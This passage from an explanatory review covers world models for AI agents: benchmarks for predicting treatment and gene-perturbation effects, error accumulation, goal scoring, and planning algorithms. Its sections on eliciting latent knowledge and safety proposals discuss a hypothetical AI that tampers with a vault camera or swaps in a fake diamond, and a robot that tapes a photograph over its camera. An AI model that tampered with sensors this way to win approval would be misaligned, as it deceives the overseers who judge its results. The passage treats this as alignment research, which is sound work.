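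Medical records also often lack the data a model needs to learn the effect of a treatment: the patient's state before and after, the treatment itself, and the time that passed. Many datasets contain isolated snapshots, or scans without the dose and timing of treatment. Some systems still try to model the full sequence. MeWM, for example, proposes treatments for a tumour, generates an image of the tumour after each one, and estimates survival from the images. These images can look realistic even if the model has predicted the effect of the treatment incorrectly.

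In their review, Liu and colleagues recommend several safeguards. One is target-trial emulation, in which researchers specify the randomised trial they would ideally run, then select and compare recorded patients as if they had taken part in it. Another is sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn the result. Researchers can also remove the treatment history or disease stage from the model's input and check whether its predictions change in ways that make clinical sense. This check can show that a model isn't using recorded information, but it can't reveal an unrecorded cause, so Liu and colleagues also call for tests on new patients before anyone uses such predictions to choose treatments.

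### Describing cells and predicting what a gene change does

Cell biologists can avoid much of this confounding by randomising. In a typical experiment, they use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn a gene up or down in many cells, with chance largely deciding which cell gets which change. They then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Researchers also use large "foundation models", trained on millions of mostly unaltered cells, to represent cells and label their types. They can therefore test whether a good description of a cell helps predict the effect of an intervention.

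Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with very simple alternatives. In one test, the models learned from 100 single-gene changes and 62 pairs, then predicted the effects of another 62 pairs. The simple alternative added the two separate effects:

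predicted activity = activity with gene A changed + activity with gene B changed − normal activity

Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum. The sum can't predict interactions, where two changes together have a surprising effect, but the deep models were no better at finding them than a baseline that predicted no change. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction no matter which genes the action changed.

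In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of altering genes that were not altered in the training data. None consistently beat either a linear model or the average of the training results. Giving the linear model gene representations from models trained on descriptions of millions of cells helped little. Representations from a far smaller set of experiments that altered genes in a different cell line helped consistently and gave the best results.

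Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. They also cite earlier studies in which foundation models had little advantage over simpler methods on other tasks. So the result doesn't show that these models describe cells very well and fail only at predicting change.

Miller and colleagues (2025) made the main reply in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, arguing that common measures such as squared error can give good and uninformative predictions nearly the same score. They tested 13 measures on 14 datasets, using predictions that should score well and others that should score badly. On the measures that reliably separated the two, deep models beat the average and the linear baselines, and sometimes beat the sum of separate effects. Poor measures can also overstate how well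 models predict. Altered cells differ from normal ones in many shared ways, so a model can score well on a comparison with normal cells without predicting anything specific to the gene. *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as established models, and proposed scoring predictions against the average altered cell instead.

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) more clearly separates describing a cell's state from predicting how it changes. This larger study tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures. For new single-gene changes, the correlation between predicted and actual gene activity was above 0.95 on most datasets. Most of that correlation came from reproducing the cell's normal state, which a small intervention hardly alters. In identifying the genes that changed most, the best method,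 PerturbNet, had an average overlap of 0.56 with the true list, and most others failed on several datasets. No method transferred effects reliably to new types of cell. The training data also lack measurements of the same cell before and after a change, because sequencing destroys the cell, so the models learn how one population differs from another.

Some newer systems learn separately how to represent something and how to predict its changes. State, from the non-profit Arc Institute, has one module that represents cells and another that predicts how they change. According to Myllia Biotechnology's *A Landmark STATE Model Publication in Cell*, State was trained on nearly 170 million cells observed without intervention and over 100 million from experiments that altered them. The Arc Institute said that, to its knowledge, State was the first model to consistently beat simple linear baselines.

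Linear models have since caught up with deep ones. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) introduced BiPert, which gives each gene change a short code that is the same in every cell line. For a new cell line, BiPert uses the measured effects of some changes to learn how the codes translate into gene activity, then predicts the effects of the rest. Across four held-out cell lines, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the true effects. State scored lower, as did COMPASS-X, the earlier linear model that BiPert generalises, which reached 0.38. A deep model with extra biological information about the genes reached 0.48.

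Sharma and Zelezniak also tried the reverse task, inferring from a cell which gene someone had altered. On cells from new donors, their linear method put the right gene in its top ten 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the best deep model. But when the training data included the same donor's cells under other conditions, the deep model scored 75% and the linear method 44%. Deep networks seem to do best close to their training data, so a benchmark that mixes familiar and unfamiliar cells can favour either method.

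The hardest public test so far, Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), gave entrants no results from gene-altering experiments on the target cells. They received only the normal gene activity of each new cell line and a list of genes to turn down. The winner, the sequencing company Illumina, combined a new algorithm with a collection of gene-altering experiments in more than 200 cell lines. The win doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed, but it fits the earlier finding that experiments on other cells are valuable training data.

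### How errors accumulate

A cell experiment usually involves one intervention and one measurement, while an agent may need to predict a long series of steps. If an agent predicts 50 steps, and each prediction has an independent 0.99 probability of being right, the probability that all are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If the probability for each step is 0.95, the probability that all 50 are right falls to about 0.08.

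In practice, prediction errors are rarely independent. One mistake can put the model in a state that never occurs, after which everything it predicts is wrong. Other mistakes matter only briefly. For example, if a model predicts that an unlocked door opens on the second push when it opens on the first, the prediction is correct again one step later.

The simulation lemma gives a guarantee that doesn't need independence. It comes from Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), and one common version makes these assumptions:

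- The state is fully observed, and the real environment and the model start in the same state.
- The agent follows the same policy in both and receives the same reward, between 0 and 1, for the same state and action.
- For every state and action, the probability that the model gives to any set of next states is off by at most ε.

The expected total reward over H steps then differs between the model and the real environment by at most

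ε × H(H − 1) / 2

The bound comes from running the model and the environment side by side, matching their random outcomes as closely as possible. At each step they separate with probability at most ε, so after t steps they have separated with probability at most tε. After they separate, their rewards can differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up tε over the steps gives the bound. It grows with the square of H, so doubling the length of a plan roughly quadruples the possible error. With a discount factor γ and no time limit, the corresponding bound is γε/(1 − γ)².

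The bound describes the worst case and is often very loose. Suppose the robot's model gives a push on an unlocked door a 0.85 chance of working instead of the true 0.9, so ε = 0.05. The robot pushes for ten steps and earns 1 for each step that begins with the door open. The lemma allows an error of 2.25 in the predicted total, but the actual error is about 0.07, because the door soon opens in both cases and then stays open. The same 0.05 error matters far more for the bet on 21 openings in a row, where the model predicts a probability of 0.033 instead of the true 0.109.

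The third assumption is the hardest to check, because prediction loss measures errors only for the actions and situations in the records. A model trained on the staff's pushes can have the lowest possible loss on those records and still be off by 0.45 for the robot's first push. Planning can make this worse by favouring actions whose results the model overrates.

An agent can limit the build-up of error by observing the world again as it acts. In model predictive control, it plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again, so each new plan starts from a real observation instead of a long chain of predictions. If each predicted step is right 95% of the time, a five-step forecast is entirely right with probability 0.77, compared with 0.08 for 50 steps. Replanning helps most when useful feedback arrives quickly. Liu and colleagues find that medical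 systems come closest to such a working loop in tasks like guiding an ultrasound probe, where each movement soon produces a new image. But the effects of a cancer treatment may take months to appear, and by then the doctor can't go back and choose another.

Observing again also doesn't help if the model makes wrong predictions from what the robot observes. In the staff's records, a push fails only when an unlocked door sticks, and the next push works with probability 0.9. A robot that learned from those records and reaches a locked door will push it, see that it is still closed, and again predict a 0.9 chance of success. The true chance is 0.08 after one failure and falls with each further failure, but the model's prediction stays at 0.9, so the robot has no reason to try the key.

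## Scoring predicted states against a goal

Even with a corrected world model, that robot would need a value function V to choose an action. A planner picks the action with the highest expected value:

best action = the a that maximises Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Planning depends on what the states mean because V has to score them against a goal. People state goals in everyday language, such as "get the door open" or "lock up for the night", but V takes the world model's states as input. Matching a goal to states is easy with a hand-written table, where someone has already labelled one of the three states "open". A learned latent state may be a list of several hundred unlabelled numbers, so the agent needs some way to tell which lists represent an open door.

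### Rewards, pictures and words

A designer can train a network to predict a reward from examples of good and bad states, then apply it to predicted states. The network's errors matter more in planning than elsewhere, because a planner looks for the highest score and so tends to find states that the network overrates. Searching more plans can therefore lead to a worse choice. Suppose one plan is truly worth 0.7 and ten others are worth 0.5, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The planner picks the best plan about two times in three. If there are 1,000 plans worth 0.5 instead of ten, the highest score among them is typically about 0.82, and the planner picks the best plan only about one time in eight.

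Rewards can also be too rare to learn from. *Semantic World Models* (Berg, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dreamer solved 1.3% of trials after training on recordings of three tabletop tasks that rewarded only success. A version that practised in the simulator, with frequent rewards for progress and a fixed starting layout, succeeded every time.

DINO-WM and many of its successors use a picture of the finished task instead. The cost of a plan is the distance between the predicted latent state ẑ and the encoded goal image:

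cost = ‖ ẑ − f(o_goal) ‖

To give the robot a goal image, someone has to photograph the result before the robot has produced it. The photograph also includes irrelevant details, such as the afternoon light and a trolley in the corridor, which can affect the distance between the predicted state and the goal. Some goals aren't visible in an image. Without the lamp, for example, no goal image can specify that the robot should lock up. Even with a suitable image, the distance can mislead. In Singh's two-room world, it stopped growing for positions far from the goal.

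An instruction in words is available before the robot acts, and it doesn't mention the light or the trolley. Its most common fault is that it omits too much. If a plan's score depends only on whether the door ends up open, the robot has no reason to use the key rather than an axe. The agent also has to connect the words to its predicted states, and three recent systems do this in different ways.

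### Asking questions about the future

Berg and colleagues started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that answers questions about images. They added an input for actions and trained the model to answer questions about what would be true after those actions. The resulting model takes an image, a sequence of actions and a question such as "Is the red star touching the blue cube?", and outputs the probability of each answer.

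Berg and colleagues made the training data from recordings of skilled and unskilled simulated robots. For each recorded image, a program picked four moments up to 20 steps later, looked up the true positions of the objects at those moments, and generated questions with correct answers. Because most blocks start apart, most answers about contact would have been "no", so they balanced the answers as well as the types of question. The finished model answered 93% of questions about future states correctly, and 88% when the blocks had unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour.

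To plan, a person turns the task into questions Qᵢ, each with a desired answer Aᵢ* and a weight Wᵢ. The value of an action sequence a from the current image S is

V(S, a) = Σ Wᵢ · p(Aᵢ* | S, a, Qᵢ)

For pushing one block to another, the questions are whether the blocks are touching (weight 0.8) and whether they are closer together (weight 0.2). In the door example, the same weights could apply to "Is the door open?" and "Is the lamp off?". If the lamp is lit and the model's probabilities are correct, turning the key and then pushing scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92, while pushing twice scores 0. With one action left, turning the key scores 0.2 and pushing scores 0. The second question rewards progress, as the value function did by assigning 0.9 to an unlocked door. In practice, the planner also adds the score after each earlier action in the sequence, which favours plans that succeed early.

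Each prediction resembles a test in a predictive state representation, since it gives the probability of a stated result after stated actions. The model approximates the transition function only for the outcomes its questions cover. It doesn't output a next state, so a planner can't use one prediction as the input to the next.

On five pushing tasks in the simulated environment LangTable, the average success rate rose from 14.4% for the starting policies to 81.6% with planning. On three stacking tasks in a second environment, OGBench, it rose from 45.3% to 76.0%. A comparison system, which generated a video frame of the future and then answered the questions about that frame, averaged 45% on the LangTable tasks and 47% on the OGBench tasks. The two systems also searched for plans differently. The comparison system tested only a small number of sampled plans, whereas the semantic model improved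 a plan by following the gradient of its score, so the results don't isolate the value of skipping the video.

The starting policies contributed a good deal to the results. Berg and colleagues trained one policy for each task on 300 expert demonstrations, and the planner refined its proposals. On three of the pushing tasks, success was 80% to 86% when planning began from the policy's proposals, but 46%, 50% and 58% when it began from random actions. The semantic model can find useful actions by itself, but the main reported results come from using it with a policy.

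People also chose the questions in advance. The exact weights hardly mattered, since equal weights lowered average success by 2.4 percentage points on LangTable and raised it by 3.3 on OGBench. Finding the right questions is harder to automate. On two-stage tasks, the average success rate was 50% with questions written by GPT-5.1 and 56% with hand-written questions, but these tasks were simple and the prompt included examples of suitable questions. For an errand in a hospital, someone would have to think to ask whether the patient is asleep.

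### Comparing a predicted future with an instruction

*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing model for finding videos that match a piece of text, instead of using questions. The model's encoder turns a video clip into a detailed latent state, and its readout compresses that state into a single vector. The readout also produces vectors for sentences, and it places a clip's vector close to the vectors of sentences that describe the clip.

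Li and colleagues kept both parts frozen and trained only a transition model between them. It receives the current image and a series of pictures of the robot's arm, drawn where each candidate action would put it, and it predicts the encoder's latent state for the video that would follow. Training used recordings of robots without any text. The readout then turns the prediction into a vector, and the planner picks the candidate with the lowest cost:

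cost = − cosine similarity (vector of the predicted future, vector of the instruction)

The transition model contains no goal and the readout contains no dynamics, so a new instruction changes only the second vector.

In the main test, a simulated arm had to put one of four cubes on the right printed image. The 288 test tasks used pictures and phrases that did not appear in training, but they needed only 12 familiar motions, and the planner chose among demonstrations of those motions. The planner succeeded in 87% of the tasks. Ten policies that map images and instructions directly to movements, trained on the same demonstrations, averaged 90% success on the training tasks but 22% on the test tasks. They generally moved correctly but went to the wrong cube or destination.

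Replacing the predictions with the latent states of what really happened raised success only to 93%, so about half of the original system's failures did not come from prediction errors. Even perfect predictions were of little use with a poor readout. With them, a smaller version of the same video-text model reached 33%, and a different video encoder reached 0%. Prediction also mattered, since the original system reached only 9% without the transition model.

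Merging prediction with judgement also reduced accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained the transition model to output the readout's final vector directly, it did as well as before on the training tasks but reached only 61% on the test tasks. A detailed prediction seems to transfer better to unanticipated instructions.

In a more realistic simulation, the language-based system completed all 70 trials, while V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model that plans towards a goal image, completed 25 when choosing from the same candidate movements. In all 45 of its failures, V-JEPA 2-AC did not identify the right object or destination. The two systems also differ in their encoders and training, so the goal image may not account for the whole gap. On a real arm, the language-based system completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place trials. In two of the five failures, it chose an object close to the right one. The system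 depends on another module to propose workable movements, and it can only distinguish outcomes that its video-text model can distinguish.

### States written as sentences

*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts states in words for longer activities such as cooking. Its output alternates between actions and descriptions of what each action changes. After "preheat the skillet", for example, the description might be that the skillet is now hot and ready for the eggs. The training examples came from about 180,000 instructional and first-person videos. One model captioned the videos at several levels of detail, and a language model turned the captions into goals, actions and changes of state.

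Distances between sentences are a poor guide to progress, so Chen and colleagues trained a separate language model, the critic, to score a plan against a goal. They started with part of a real sequence of steps and either continued it correctly, added a step from an unrelated task, or shuffled its order. The critic learned to give the correct continuation a better score than the original part, and the other two a worse one. This required no human ratings, but a sequence that makes sense can still fail. For example, the critic can learn that people turn a key before pushing a door without learning how often the door then opens.

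Five people compared this system's plans with those of other models in 550 pairs. When the system chose the lowest-cost plan out of 20, it scored 1,261 on the Elo scale used in chess, ahead of 1,099 for Llama-4-Maverick, a far larger model. Chen and colleagues report a 27% gain over their own system without search, which scored 992. However, elsewhere they describe that version as picking the plan with the highest cost. If so, the gap shows that the critic can tell better plans from worse ones, but overstates the benefit of search over taking the first plan. The percentage also means little because Elo has no natural zero. A lead of 269 points corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons.

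The critic was much better on material like its training data. In one test, it had to find the point at which a plan had achieved its goal, before irrelevant steps followed. It was right 98% of the time on instructional videos, 93% on first-person videos and 50% on a collection of plans from other sources. The plans in that collection listed actions without describing the resulting states, which may explain part of the drop. Removing the state descriptions from first-person kitchen recordings lowered accuracy from 90% to 64%, so the critic relied on predicted states as well as the order of the actions.

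### The diamond in the vault

If the robot taped a photograph of an open door over its camera, an accurate world model would predict an image of an open door, and a score based on that image would be high. The semantic model of Berg and colleagues is partly protected because its training answers came from the simulator's true positions. Outside a simulator, the answers would have to come from people or from models looking at images. Berg and colleagues found that a vision-language model was 87% to 92% accurate at this task, but accuracy on ordinary images doesn't show how well it would do when a plan changes the images themselves.

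*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that controls a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions that lead to videos they would approve of. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce a video that looks just as good.

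To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training a reporter, a network that takes the predictor's internal activity as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly. A direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words, while a human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, which is when people need the reporter to be right.

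Errors in the training data can even give the wrong reporter a higher score. If people misjudge 10 of 1,000 training videos, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

One remedy is to collect examples that would fool an observer. A person could operate the vault, tamper with it on purpose, and record what really happened. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates a person who has thought of every trick people know. AI assistants could help people understand more tricks. However, some knowledge may be easier to acquire by training a predictor than to explain to people, and then the predictor would still have knowledge that people lack. People might instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then they couldn't use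 it to label the examples.

Other proposals keep the same examples and penalise features that the human simulator is likely to have. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to each.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | In a very large predictor, translating "diamond" may be more complex still |
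| Computing time | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Human reasoning about the training examples may be cheap to imitate |
| Use of results from late in the predictor's computation | The human simulator needs the finished video | A reporter can stop early, as soon as it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe |
| Working with many different predictors | The human simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | A reporter can check for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with the rest |
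| Inconsistent answers across situations | The human simulator treats each video separately | A reporter may find a cheap way to keep false answers consistent |

These counterexamples show that each method could fail for some conceivable predictor, though not necessarily for the predictors people actually build. Christiano and colleagues ask for a solution that works in the worst case because they worry about systems far more capable than today's. They consider some of the counterexamples not fully conclusive, especially those about computing time. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

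The story also assumes an accurate predictor. A world model trained on recordings without any tampering may be wrong about what tampering does, in which case the planner is more likely to be misled by false predictions than by true predictions of a false picture. Better world models reduce the risk from false predictions but increase the risk from true predictions of a false picture.

In early 2022 the three researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, though most proposals explored approaches it had already considered. It later began looking for unusual causes instead of honest answers, an approach introduced in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. If predictions of a visible diamond normally result from one pattern of internal activity, a prediction with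 a different cause is suspect. This method could detect the photograph taped over the camera without anyone finding where the network represents "open door". It could also raise false alarms, because an unfamiliar cause may be harmless.

A more recent method, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a language model under overseers of differing quality and tells it how good each one is. Once the model is deployed, the method asks it to behave as it would under an ideal overseer. The hope is that the model will use knowledge that no actual overseer could check. The training data doesn't determine whether it will do this or imitate a slightly better human judge, which is the ambiguity Christiano and colleagues started with.

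### What a goal refers to

Christiano and colleagues consider only questions with clear answers, while Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) addresses a more general difficulty. People care about things such as trees, cars and the happiness of others. They infer these things from what they see and hear, so a statistical model of a person's beliefs represents them as latent variables, which are quantities the person never observes directly. But people want the things themselves to go well, not just their estimates of them. For example, someone can want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy, even if they never find out whether the friend is.

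To help someone whose goal is defined in terms of their own model of the world, a system has to determine which parts of the world, or of its own world model, correspond to the variables in that person's model. Sometimes a variable corresponds to nothing. For example, if someone cares about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, no fact about the world determines how well their goal has been met.

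Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows someone pictures from possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves but often fails to notice other genocides, so the system learns to prefer genocides that stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead would require them to predict the actions' effects, which is the task they needed help with. Some actions may not fit their understanding of the world, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a medieval person's.

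A system that plans with the person's model may predict poorly, but the person's goal may have no definite meaning in the system's own model. This problem is less severe for ordinary objects. Wentworth points out that "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the world and helps with prediction, so a very different model would probably represent it too. The same is probably true of "locked", since any model that accurately predicts what happens when the door is pushed needs a variable that behaves like the bolt. "The patient is comfortable" is a harder case, because a robot may be able to predict everything it will observe without a variable for comfort.

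### When the model changes

The same mismatch can arise within a single agent. If a programmer defines a goal over the states of one model, and the agent then learns a better model with different states, the goal no longer applies to anything the agent predicts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, a system whose goal concerns the movement of atoms would face one after adopting a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects.

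De Blanc's answer is a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. If U scores old states, then the expected value of U under φ scores new ones. To find φ, his method also looks for a map ψ in the other direction, and asks each model to imitate the other. For every action, with T_old and T_new as the two transition functions, it tries to achieve

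ψ ∘ T_old ∘ φ ≈ T_new and φ ∘ T_new ∘ ψ ≈ T_old

Under the first condition, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give the same result as predicting in the new model. Similar conditions apply to the sensor readings. The idea is close to bisimulation, but it compares the states of two models and allows small mismatches.

In de Blanc's test, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. Its model of the corridor has four positions, and is then replaced by one with five. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one with near certainty, and matched the new middle position about equally to the two old middle positions. The agent's goal became the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

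This example was easy because the agent could see when it was at an end. The method uses only the structure of the two models and ignores the names of their states, so it can't distinguish states that behave alike, such as the unlocked doors to the broom cupboard and the patient's room. A map that swaps these two states gets the same score as the correct one, and a robot using it would deliver the medicine to the cupboard. De Blanc also notes that the method works only for models with finitely many states and becomes impractical for large ones.

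An agent could avoid such crises if its goals referred only to its observations, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the agent's surroundings, not its inputs. It would also bring back the problem of an agent meeting its goal by putting a photograph over its camera.

### Safety proposals that rest on a world model

Two prominent safety proposals depend on solving these problems for at least one kind of goal, avoiding harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that an AI system's behaviour meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does.

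A verifier's guarantee about a plan applies to the world model, which may differ from the real environment. Suppose the verifier proves that a 50-step plan causes harm in the model with a probability of at most 0.001, and that the model's one-step error is at most 0.0001. Under the assumptions of the simulation lemma, the model and the real environment diverge within 50 steps with a probability of at most 0.005, so the true probability of harm is at most 0.006. To calculate this bound, engineers have to know the model's error even for actions that nobody has recorded, and they have to define harm in terms of the model's states. If their definition covers injuries but not locking a patient in, the verifier could correctly prove that a plan meets the harm limit even though the plan locks a patient in.

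In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions using those theories, weighted by how well the evidence supports them. It could act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate was too high.

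Averaging the predictions of several theories, weighted by their probabilities, guards against a world model that is confident but wrong. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.001, while another has a probability of 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.0009 + 0.02, or about 0.02. A guardrail with a limit of 0.01 would block the action, but would have allowed it if it had used only the more probable theory. Averaging helps only if at least one of the theories predicts the harm, so it would not help a robot that considered only the theory that all doors are unlocked.

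The guardrail must also estimate harm itself, rather than whether people would report harm. Bengio and colleagues want the system to treat a written statement as evidence that somebody wrote it, and to treat the statement's truth as a hidden cause that its theories must infer. This is meant to produce the translator rather than the human simulator. If the system instead learned to predict people's reports, covering the camera would lower its estimate of harm without making anyone safer.

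## Choosing an action by planning

An agent that can predict states and score them still has to decide which actions to try out in its model. The usual method is a loop:

1. Encode the latest observation as a state.
2. Propose many sequences of actions.
3. Roll out each sequence in the world model.
4. Score the predicted states against the goal.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, observe the result, and start again.

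This is model predictive control. Some systems carry out several actions before planning again, which saves computing time but relies more on the model.

### Three actions at the door

Suppose the robot has just reached a closed door with no lamp and has three actions left. Its goal is to have the door open at the end. Half of all closed doors are locked. With the true transition table, the plan "push, turn the key, push" changes the probabilities as follows.

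| | Closed, unlocked | Closed, locked | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the first push | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| After the key | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| After the second push | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.90 |

Three pushes without the key can open the door only if it was unlocked at the start. The first push opens it with probability 0.45. The second raises the total probability to 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.495, and the third raises it to 0.495 + 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.4995, or about 0.50.

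The earlier model that merges locked and unlocked doors predicts that every push at a closed door has a 0.45 chance of working and that the key has no effect. Its predicted chance of success therefore depends only on the number of pushes: 0.45 for one, 0.70 for two and 0.83 for three.

There are eight possible plans.

| Plan | True chance of success | Merged model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Push, key, push | 0.90 | 0.70 |
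| Push, push, push | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Push, push, key | 0.495 | 0.70 |
| Key, push, push | 0.495 | 0.70 |
| One push and two turns of the key, in any order | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Three turns of the key | 0 | 0 |

A planner using the merged model therefore picks three pushes, which work only half the time. Planning again after each push doesn't help, because the model represents a door that has just stayed shut when pushed the same way as any other closed door.

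### Searching when there are too many plans

A planner can check all eight plans, but there are more than a million plans that are 20 actions long, and a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. In these cases, planners search only some of the possibilities.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses earlier results to guide which action sequences it tries next. It starts with a probability distribution over action sequences, often a Gaussian for each number in each action. In each round, it draws a batch of sequences, rolls them out, and refits the distribution to the best few. After a set number of rounds, it returns the distribution's mean as the plan.

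In the door example, the distribution is the probability of pushing at each step, which starts at one half. Suppose the first batch contains each of the eight plans once, and the planner keeps the best two. With the true model, these are "push, key, push" and "push, push, push". Every plan in the next batch therefore pushes at the first and third steps, and about half of them turn the key at the second. The best plans in that batch all turn the key, so the search settles on the right plan in two rounds.

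Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, uses every sample instead of only the best. It adds random noise to its current plan to make many variants, rolls them out, and replaces the plan with their weighted average. A variant with cost Sᵢ gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(−Sᵢ/λ) / Σ exp(−Sⱼ/λ)

where λ is a temperature. With λ = 1, variants costing 1, 2 and 3 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A lower temperature shifts more weight to the cheapest. Both methods average plans, which can go wrong when two good plans differ. If one route passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average runs into it.

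Gradient-based planning needs a world model that is a differentiable network and actions that are continuous numbers. It rolls out one sequence, calculates how a small change in each action would change the final cost, and adjusts every action accordingly:

a ← a − η · ∂cost/∂a

Here η is the step size. Each round takes one rollout and one backward pass through it, instead of hundreds of rollouts. But the search can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even if a very different plan would be much better.

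Tree search suits separate choices, such as pushing or turning the key, and can account for what the agent will observe along the way. The tree branches at each action and each possible observation, and the planner calculates the value of each branch by working backwards from the ends. If the first push fails and two actions remain, the door is locked with probability 10/11. Turning the key and pushing again then succeeds with probability 10/11 × 0.9 = 0.82, while pushing twice more succeeds with probability 1/11 × 0.99 = 0.09. The planner therefore uses 0.82 as the value of the branch after a failed push. Pushing first has a total success probability of 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.82 = 0.90, compared with 0.495 for turning the key first.

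A tree of possible actions can quickly become too large to search completely. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly follows a path down the tree, favouring actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. At the end of the path, it adds a new state, estimates its value, and updates the average score of every action along the path.

An agent can also do this work in advance, by training a policy on imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a recorded state. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of steps. Training then makes actions more likely if they led to better results than the value function expected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target used in the Dreamer systems for the value of a predicted state:

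Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(zₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

In this formula, λ is a number between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to MPPI's temperature. At λ = 0, the target is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. At λ = 1, the target adds up all the rewards in the rollout and uses the value function only at the end. The value function lets a short rollout account for consequences that come after it ends.

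### Models that predict only what planning needs

The planners described so far all use predictions of the environment, but tree search only needs the value of each branch. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) describes MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that relied on this.

MuZero has three networks. One turns recent observations into a latent state. Another takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. The last takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy, which the tree search uses to find promising moves. In training, the system runs the model through a few recorded actions and adjusts the networks so that the reward matches the one received, the value matches the game's outcome, and the policy matches how often the search tried each move. Nothing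 requires the latent states to match later observations or to represent the positions of pieces. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero, an earlier system with built-in rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues set out the principle behind this in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In a simplified form, a model P̂ is value equivalent to the real environment P, for a set of value functions, if it predicts the same rewards and satisfies

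Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state, action and value function v in the set.

Suppose the robot has one action left and values an open door at 1 and a closed one at 0. If pushing an unlocked door opens it 90% of the time, a model could predict that the push always leads to a single state worth 0.9. No real door is ever in that state, but the value of the push is correct. MuZero has to handle chance this way because its second network predicts only one next state for each action.

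Adding value functions rules out more models. A model that uses the door's three real states must have the right probability of reaching "open" to match the function that gives 1 to an open door and 0 to the others. It must also have the right probability of reaching "unlocked" to match a second function that gives 1 to an open door, 0.9 to an unlocked door and 0 to a locked one. The remaining probability belongs to "locked", so these two functions determine the whole transition table. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues that an agent competent at many goals must know the transition probabilities.

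However, a value-equivalent model for a single goal may omit everything irrelevant to that goal. The state worth 0.9 contains no information about whether the door is locked, so it can't help an agent plan to lock up at night. MuZero's model is a world model in the sense used here only to the extent that its predictions specify what actions do.

### Planning towards a picture on a robot arm

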